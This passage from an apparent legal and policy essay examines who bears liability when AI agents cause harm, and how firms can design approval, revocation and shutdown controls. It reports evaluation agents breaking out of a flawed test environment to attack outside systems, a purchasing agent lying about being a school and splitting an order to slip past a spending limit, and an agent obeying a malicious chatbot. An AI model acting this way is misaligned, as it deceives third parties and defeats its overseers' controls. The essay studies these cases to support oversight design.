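What OpenAI's employees knew, and when, could matter here. According to LASST's complaint, agents had reached the internet by May 26. OpenAI took a compromised system offline on July 5 and resumed the evaluations on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face began on July 10. If employees knew on July 7 that agents had been reaching outside systems, OpenAI's legal position is much worse than if they thought they had fixed an internal fault. California's phrase "ignored or missed" covers both possibilities, since ignoring a sign suggests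 knowledge and missing one suggests only negligence.

### Was the test an abnormally dangerous activity?

Strict liability for dangerous activities would avoid the argument about what OpenAI knew. The standard example is blasting with explosives, where the company that sets off the charge pays for the damage however careful it was. Like blasting, testing the hacking abilities of hundreds of agents with safeguards removed is uncommon, which meets part of the legal standard.

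The rest of the test is harder to satisfy because the Restatement requires a highly significant risk of physical harm, and copying datasets is not physical harm. A claimant would have a better argument if escaped agents had shut down a hospital's equipment.

Strict liability also requires that the risk remain high even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a tank car near Chicago, and the cleanup cost almost $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable because careful handling could have prevented the leak, which made negligence law adequate. OpenAI could likewise argue that negligence law is adequate because a test environment can be properly isolated. California's allegation that the environment was "flawed and exploitable" supports a negligence claim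 but weakens a strict liability claim, since it suggests that a better environment would have contained the agents.

Strict liability would matter most in the situation Hawthorne raises, where reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. If even the best available test environment sometimes fails, an injured company could argue that a developer who chooses to run such tests should pay for the failures.

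### Could using the test results ratify the break-in?

Suppose a developer learns that its agents hacked another company during an evaluation, and then uses the results. If the agents are only tools, the developer has nothing to ratify because it ran the test itself. If a court treated them as legal agents, § 7.04 would make the developer liable for a tort it ratified. A developer that had investigated the incident would struggle to claim that it didn't know the facts.

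Whether the developer has ratified the intrusion should depend on how it uses the results. Ratification would be more plausible if the developer advertised a score that it knew its agents had obtained by hacking, or kept another company's private data and trained a model on it, because it would then be keeping a benefit of the intrusion, like the company that merges code containing data its agent copied from a customer. The developer does not approve the break-in by studying the logs to find out what went wrong, or by citing it as a reason to delay a model's release.

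The case is harder if the developer trains its next model on records of the successful attack to make that model better at hacking. The developer could say that it was learning from an accident. The victim could reply that the developer had used the break-in to improve its product, and a jury might agree if managers had called the attack a success internally.

OpenAI could not have ratified the attack on Hugging Face by resuming the evaluations on July 7, because the attack had not happened yet. OpenAI has since called the attack a serious incident and tightened its controls, which is evidence that it did not approve. Ratification would probably add little to a negligence claim for ordinary damages, but it could help a claimant seek punitive damages in California, where the conduct of a company's senior managers matters to such claims.

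### The federal debate over liability

In late 2026, the Trump administration favored lawsuits over new rules to make AI companies careful. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued that existing liability laws work better than new regulation.

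Bessent's statement is closer to strict liability than to existing law. Under existing law, a claimant usually has to prove carelessness, a defect or a broken promise, and may lose because the harm was only financial. Stanciuc also cites Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and warns that an AI agent might do something criminal by human standards and leave nobody liable. The Hugging Face intrusion partly supports him. OpenAI may well be liable for something, but claimants may be unable to prove the state of mind that the hacking laws require.

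On October 9, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. This followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a false tip to police during testing. The notice puts political pressure on developers, but it cannot by itself give an injured company a right to sue.

Two proposals in Congress would change when developers are liable. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

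The Hawley-Murphy bill would make clear that developers have a duty, but the parties would still argue about what was reasonable. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a developer could argue that an isolated test environment was a reasonable limit, and the victim could argue that this particular one was not. The bill might not help a company like PocketOS at all, since its agent used a working token and needed little hacking skill.

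Trahan's approach would spare claimants that argument. One advantage is that the developer usually knows most about how a model fails and can spread the cost across its customers through prices or insurance. The main objection is that developers would pay for harm they could not reasonably prevent, while customers would have less reason to be careful with passwords and backups. Congress could reduce that carelessness by having courts cut awards to claimants who were also at fault, as most states already do in negligence cases.

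## How should approval, revocation and shutdown be designed?

A firm can prevent many disputes over its AI agent by limiting what the agent can do, checking how it got its results and keeping a reliable way to stop it. US law doesn't prescribe these controls for an ordinary purchasing agent, so the firm has to design them around the rules a court would apply in a dispute. Some controls prevent unauthorized acts, while others only help the firm prove that it didn't approve one. The second kind can hurt the firm if its managers ignore what those controls reveal.

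### Limits the agent cannot override

Private instructions rarely protect a principal, so the firm is safer if the agent cannot place a forbidden order. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends this kind of limit over instructions in a prompt. If an agent should not use a tool, the system should deny it access.

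One of the framework's case studies is Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company that uses an AI agent for its payroll. Each month the human resources director issues a credential that sets which employee records the agent can use and how much money it can transfer. Hardware outside the agent's control blocks anything else.

A spending limit can prevent an unauthorized purchase only if it applies before the contract is made. Desai and Riedl imagine a historian who asks an AI agent to find works on an obscure theory but sets no maximum price. The agent tries to buy a rare book for $24 million, and her card company declines the charge. The decline stops the sale because the seller charges the card before completing it. The laptop seller might ship on credit, and then the contract would exist before any bank was asked to approve a payment. A firm that buys on credit needs a gateway, a program that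 checks each order before it leaves the firm.

A gateway with a $50,000 limit would block the $53,000 laptop order. But it would allow a $3,000 service plan on top of the $47,000 laptops, because the total would not exceed the limit. The firm therefore also needs a list of permitted products. The limit should apply to the total of the agent's orders for the task, or the agent could buy the plan separately. None of these controls would catch the lie about the school, because sending it involved no spending.

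### What the approver should see

Under § 4.06, ratification depends on what the principal knew. The system should therefore list everything the agent did outside its mandate before asking a manager to accept the result. For the laptops, the list might read: "The agent told the seller we are a school. The seller then cut the price by $110 per laptop."

A separate program should write this report from the agent's messages and orders, because the agent's own summary may be incomplete, though the program can miss things too. The report also makes it harder for a firm to claim it didn't know what the agent did, so the firm gains little from the report unless someone has the time and authority to act on it.

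IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, and suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. A manager who had to type "I accept this discount although we are not a school" would probably stop and think. In another case study, Tencent's coding assistant explains commands in plain language, for example that a command will copy a database without changing it.

### Approving the result but not the means

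The system could prompt the manager to say separately whether the firm wants the result and whether it approves of how the agent got it. The second answer is most useful when the agent has committed a tort. An engineer who wants the code, but not the intrusion used to get it, could then record her disapproval.

For a contract, two separate answers could mislead the manager. Under Section 4.07, the firm cannot ratify the $940 price and reject the lie that produced it. A screen with separate "accept" buttons for the laptops, the service plan and the discount would offer choices the firm doesn't have. The screen should instead let the manager ratify the whole order, repudiate all of it or propose a new deal to the seller.

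Even the "repudiate" button needs a warning, because the order may already bind the firm if the software is a tool or had apparent authority. Refusing to perform the order would then be a breach of contract. For a large order, the firm should get legal advice before anyone clicks the button.

### Time to return the goods

Using the laptops is evidence that the firm has accepted the order. A holding period gives the manager time to read the report before anyone uses them. During that period, warehouse staff would leave the boxes sealed and record them as "received, not approved."

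The firm can't impose this period on the seller. The Uniform Commercial Code gives buyers a reasonable chance to inspect goods, but mainly so they can reject goods that don't match the contract. A firm that wants to return laptops because its agent shouldn't have ordered them should negotiate that right in advance. If the seller allows returns for 14 days, the firm might give its manager two days to decide, which leaves time to deal with absences and mistakes.

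Desai and Riedl point to purchase alerts and chargebacks, in which a card company reverses a payment. In their example, a shopper whose agent buys a $399 phonograph gets an alert because she asked for one on any purchase over $250. She can then contest the charge. But a chargeback only returns the money, so the seller can still sue for the price if the contract is binding.

A holding period doesn't help once an agent has deleted a database or sent an email, so these actions need approval beforehand. IMDA lists permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments among the actions that may need approval. A purchasing agent might send hundreds of messages a day, so the firm could require approval only for messages that commit the firm to something or state facts about it.

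### Notice and records

A "reject" button that only updates the firm's own database leaves the seller believing it has a sale, and the firm's silence may later count as consent. The button should send the seller a notice that identifies the order, corrects any false statement, describes the condition of the goods and offers to return them. The firm should also ask for a reply, since another AI agent may be reading the seller's mail.

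The firm should record who opened each report and when, what it displayed, and what they decided. Without a copy of the screen, a court might assume that the manager saw information that the system added later. IMDA also recommends that nobody be able to delete the logs of an agent's failures. The records of who opened each report can't prove that the manager understood it. They will also show if she read it on Monday and did nothing until Friday.

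### Stopping in six steps

Switching off an AI agent can leave its passwords, scheduled orders and helper programs active. A safer procedure has six steps:

1. **Halt new actions.** Block the agent's orders and messages at the gateway, because an agent can lose or ignore an instruction to stop. Freeze the program instead of deleting it, which could destroy evidence.
2. **Cancel credentials and queued tasks.** Withdraw its logins and payment access, tell the bank, and remove scheduled orders.
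3. **Reach subagents.** Cancel any credentials the agent passed to other programs, and notify any other vendors involved.
4. **Tell counterparties.** Write to sellers that have dealt with the agent or are still negotiating with it.
5. **Preserve evidence.** Save the messages, logs and instructions, and turn off automatic deletion.
6. **Decide about past acts.** Ratify, repudiate or renegotiate each transaction separately.

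The firm can complete the first three steps in seconds if it has prepared for them. The last may take days, and the firm should contact the sellers before completing it.

Credentials that expire quickly reduce the harm if a seller doesn't learn that one has been revoked. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that the expiry time sets the longest period for which others can rely on a revoked credential. Suppose an agent can place one $1,000 order a minute. With a 15-minute credential, it could commit the firm to about $15,000 after the revocation. A two-minute credential would reduce that to about $2,000.

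Anyone who works with the agent should be able to pause it, but only a few people should be able to restart it. The firm should also give sellers a contact address for complaints. Some events should trigger a response automatically:

| Event | Automatic response | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries once to exceed its spending limit | Refuse the order | The manager, at the next review |
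| The agent keeps trying, or splits the order to avoid the limit | Pause all its purchases | The manager, that day |
| A seller complains | Pause dealings with that seller | The manager, that day |
| A check finds that the agent lied to a seller | Pause all its orders and messages | The manager, with legal advice |
| The agent uses a login it wasn't given, or acts after a stop | Cancel all its credentials | The security team, immediately |

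If nobody responds to an alert, the agent should stay paused, and the alert should go to a second person after a set time, such as an hour. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent tries something new that the company has no approval policy for.

Denying new actions still leaves a seller waiting to hear about an earlier order. After one business day, the system could tell the seller that the firm is reviewing the order and has not approved it. This notice would make it harder to treat the firm's silence as consent, though if the firm keeps the goods, that protection would last only a short time. The system should not ratify or repudiate the order on its own, because ratification requires an informed choice and a mistaken repudiation could be a breach.

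### The laptop order under this design

On Monday the AI agent tells the seller that the firm is a school, negotiates a price of $940 per laptop and tries to order 50 with the $6,000 service plan. The gateway blocks the order because it exceeds $50,000 and includes a product that isn't on the list. The agent removes the plan and tries again. The new order costs $47,000, so the gateway lets it through, and the seller ships the laptops that evening.

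Overnight, a separate program compares the agent's messages with basic facts about the firm and finds the lie. It pauses the agent at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and cancels the order for 20 more laptops, so the second seller never receives the same false statement. The manager is away, so an hour later the alert goes to her deputy, who opens the report at 11 a.m.

At noon the deputy writes to the seller that the firm is not a school, won't rely on the discount, and will keep the laptops sealed when they arrive. She offers to return them at the firm's expense or to consider a business price. The seller asks for its list price of $1,050, which would bring the total to $52,500. That is more than the firm wants to pay, so the deputy repudiates the whole order and the seller collects the laptops.

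According to the records, nobody at the firm knew about the lie before 11 a.m. on Tuesday, and the firm corrected it an hour later. The seller would struggle to prove that the firm ratified the lie or knowingly took advantage of it, but it might still claim its shipping costs.

A court might decide that the software was a tool and that the firm had no right to repudiate its own order. The deputy should therefore ask the seller to confirm in writing that it has canceled the sale. The seller has a reason to agree, since the false statement probably entitled it to cancel anyway.

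Under this design, the lie was discovered only after the seller had acted on it. To keep the lie from reaching the seller, the firm would have had to check each message before the agent sent it, which would slow every negotiation.

### Three published proposals

Desai and Riedl rely mostly on controls that sellers and banks already have. An AI agent acts on other computers by sending requests through an application programming interface (API), which defines what a request must contain and what the other computer will do in response. The other computer can reject a request. In the laptop dispute, the seller's system could have required proof of school status before offering the discount.

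They also argue that mistaken purchases are in nobody's interest, so sellers and banks will reject AI agents that cause too many returns. This is convincing for a $24 million book that the buyer can't pay for, but less so for a $6,000 service plan, because the seller profits from the plan and the firm can afford it. Sellers and banks have good reasons to check whether a buyer can pay, but less reason to check whether the buyer's agent is following instructions.

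Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which a registry would link each AI agent to a legally responsible person. Contracts would pair ordinary legal wording with clauses that software can apply, and a "legal interlock" outside the AI model would check each legally significant act against them. The interlock could allow the act, deny it, forward it for a decision elsewhere or escalate it to a person. Revoking an agent's authority would invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its subagents, and other participants' systems would then refuse to deal with the agent and its subagents.

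AULA fits the law of notice better than the other two proposals. Participants could agree by contract that a recorded revocation counts as notice, which would make it hard for a seller to claim that it reasonably relied on the agent afterwards. But Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that legislation would have to decide whether the registry gives notice to anyone outside such a contract. They also admit that an agent could respect a spending limit, deal only with approved companies and still mislead customers. They propose a second check that assesses the agent's conduct against the contract's ordinary wording. This might catch the lie about the school, but it would be less predictable than a spending limit.

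Singapore's framework is the broadest of the three and the easiest to adopt, because a company can apply it without waiting for sellers or a registry. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, calls it the first of its kind. IMDA revised it in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework gives much more guidance on preventing and detecting errors than on what to tell a seller afterwards.

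| Proposal | Who applies the controls | What has been tested |
|---|---|---|
| Desai and Riedl | Sellers, banks and developers | Payment controls have long handled human purchases, but the article offers no experiment with AI agents |
| Blycha and colleagues | Every participant, through a shared registry | A simulation is under way, with no results yet |
| IMDA | The company that deploys the agent | Companies describe their own controls and some tests of agents, without measuring how much harm the controls prevented |

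The nearest evidence for AULA comes from a simpler system for government advice. Blycha and colleagues cite a study by Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino, who put fixed checks between users and four leading AI models. The checks improved every model's results across about 12,600 scored responses. However, the study tested only single answers to questions, and its recommendations exclude AI agents.

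In the Singapore case studies, Google and government agencies jointly tested AI agents that operate a computer as a person would. When applying for social assistance, the agent often included personal details the application didn't need. In another test, it sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses because a malicious chatbot told it to. These results show why agents need limits, but not how well any particular limit works.

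Raji and Bashir labeled only one of the 21 works they reviewed as empirical, a study of practitioners' views. The best measurement of any feature discussed here still comes from Anthropic's study, in which an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Nobody appears to have tested whether a holding period or a list of out-of-mandate acts changes what managers accept.

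### What the controls cost

Frequent approval requests cause approval fatigue, and Desai and Riedl expect them to frustrate users as well. One way to reduce them is to sort tasks by how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Dayos, a software company described in the Singapore framework, did this with its internal IT requests. Its agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't work on the riskiest 10%.

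IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they respond, because fast, uniform approval may mean that reviewers aren't reading the requests. It may also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. A company could tell the difference by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that a careful reviewer should reject.

Delay can also cost money. If the seller's $940 offer was genuine but expired while the manager was at lunch, and the next best price was $1,000, the firm would pay $3,000 more for 50 laptops. The firm can avoid most of this cost by letting the agent complete purchases within its mandate and holding only those outside it for approval.

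Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause harm. The agent might have paid for goods without sending the delivery address, or moved half of a customer's records to a new database. Knight Capital's staff made the firm's losses worse when they removed new code from servers that were working correctly. The designer should decide on a safe stopping point for each task in advance. When a full stop would be too costly, Blycha and colleagues suggest narrowing what the agent can do, for example by letting it finish existing deliveries but not place new orders.

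Someone also has to take over the work when an agent is shut down, because the firm may owe damages if it misses deadlines in its existing contracts. IMDA warns that employees who rely on agents may forget how to do critical tasks manually. A company that can't operate without its agent will hesitate to stop it, even if the shutdown control works well.

Adding controls carries little risk of extra liability if the software is a tool, because the user is already responsible for how they use it. The risk is larger with a vendor, because close control over how the vendor works could make the customer vicariously liable for its torts. But setting standards is different from directing daily work. In *Patterson v. Domino's Pizza* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that Domino's was not vicariously liable for alleged sexual harassment by a supervisor at a franchised store, because it imposed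 detailed standards but did not control how the franchisee hired, supervised and disciplined its staff. By analogy, a customer could require a spending limit and a stop control without running the vendor's business.

A company may also fear that adding a control after an accident will look like an admission that it should have had one earlier. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents a claimant from using later safety measures to prove negligence or a defect. A claimant can still use them for other purposes, such as proving that the control was feasible if the company disputes that.

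### Can a contract say that acceptance never ratifies?

A company might want its contract with an AI vendor to state that accepting a result never ratifies an unauthorized act. Ratification can release an agent from liability to its principal, so if the vendor acted as the company's agent, the clause could help the company keep the laptops and still claim its losses from the vendor. Courts usually let businesses divide losses between themselves this way.

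No US court appears to have ruled on such a clause for an AI agent. Parties can waive contract terms by their behavior, so a customer that knew about an unauthorized purchase, used the goods for a year and never complained to the vendor might have waived the clause.

The clause can't take rights away from people who never agreed to it, such as the laptop seller or someone whose database the agent entered without permission. A manager who knowingly keeps the discount still shows consent by her conduct, regardless of the firm's contract with its vendor. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the common law governs harm to outsiders. They add that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which advises on how English law applies to new technology, has left open how advance agreements about risk interact with negligence, agency and vicarious liability when several AI agents are involved.

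The firm would get more protection from a clause in its contract with the seller requiring a named manager's written approval for any product other than laptops. If they had agreed to this when the firm opened its account, the seller could not reasonably treat a signature for the delivery as approval of the service plan. A person with authority should agree to the clause before the AI agent starts buying, because if it appears only in the disputed order, the firm can't easily rely on it while denying that the order is binding.

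Even this clause would not let the firm keep a discount that its agent got by lying.
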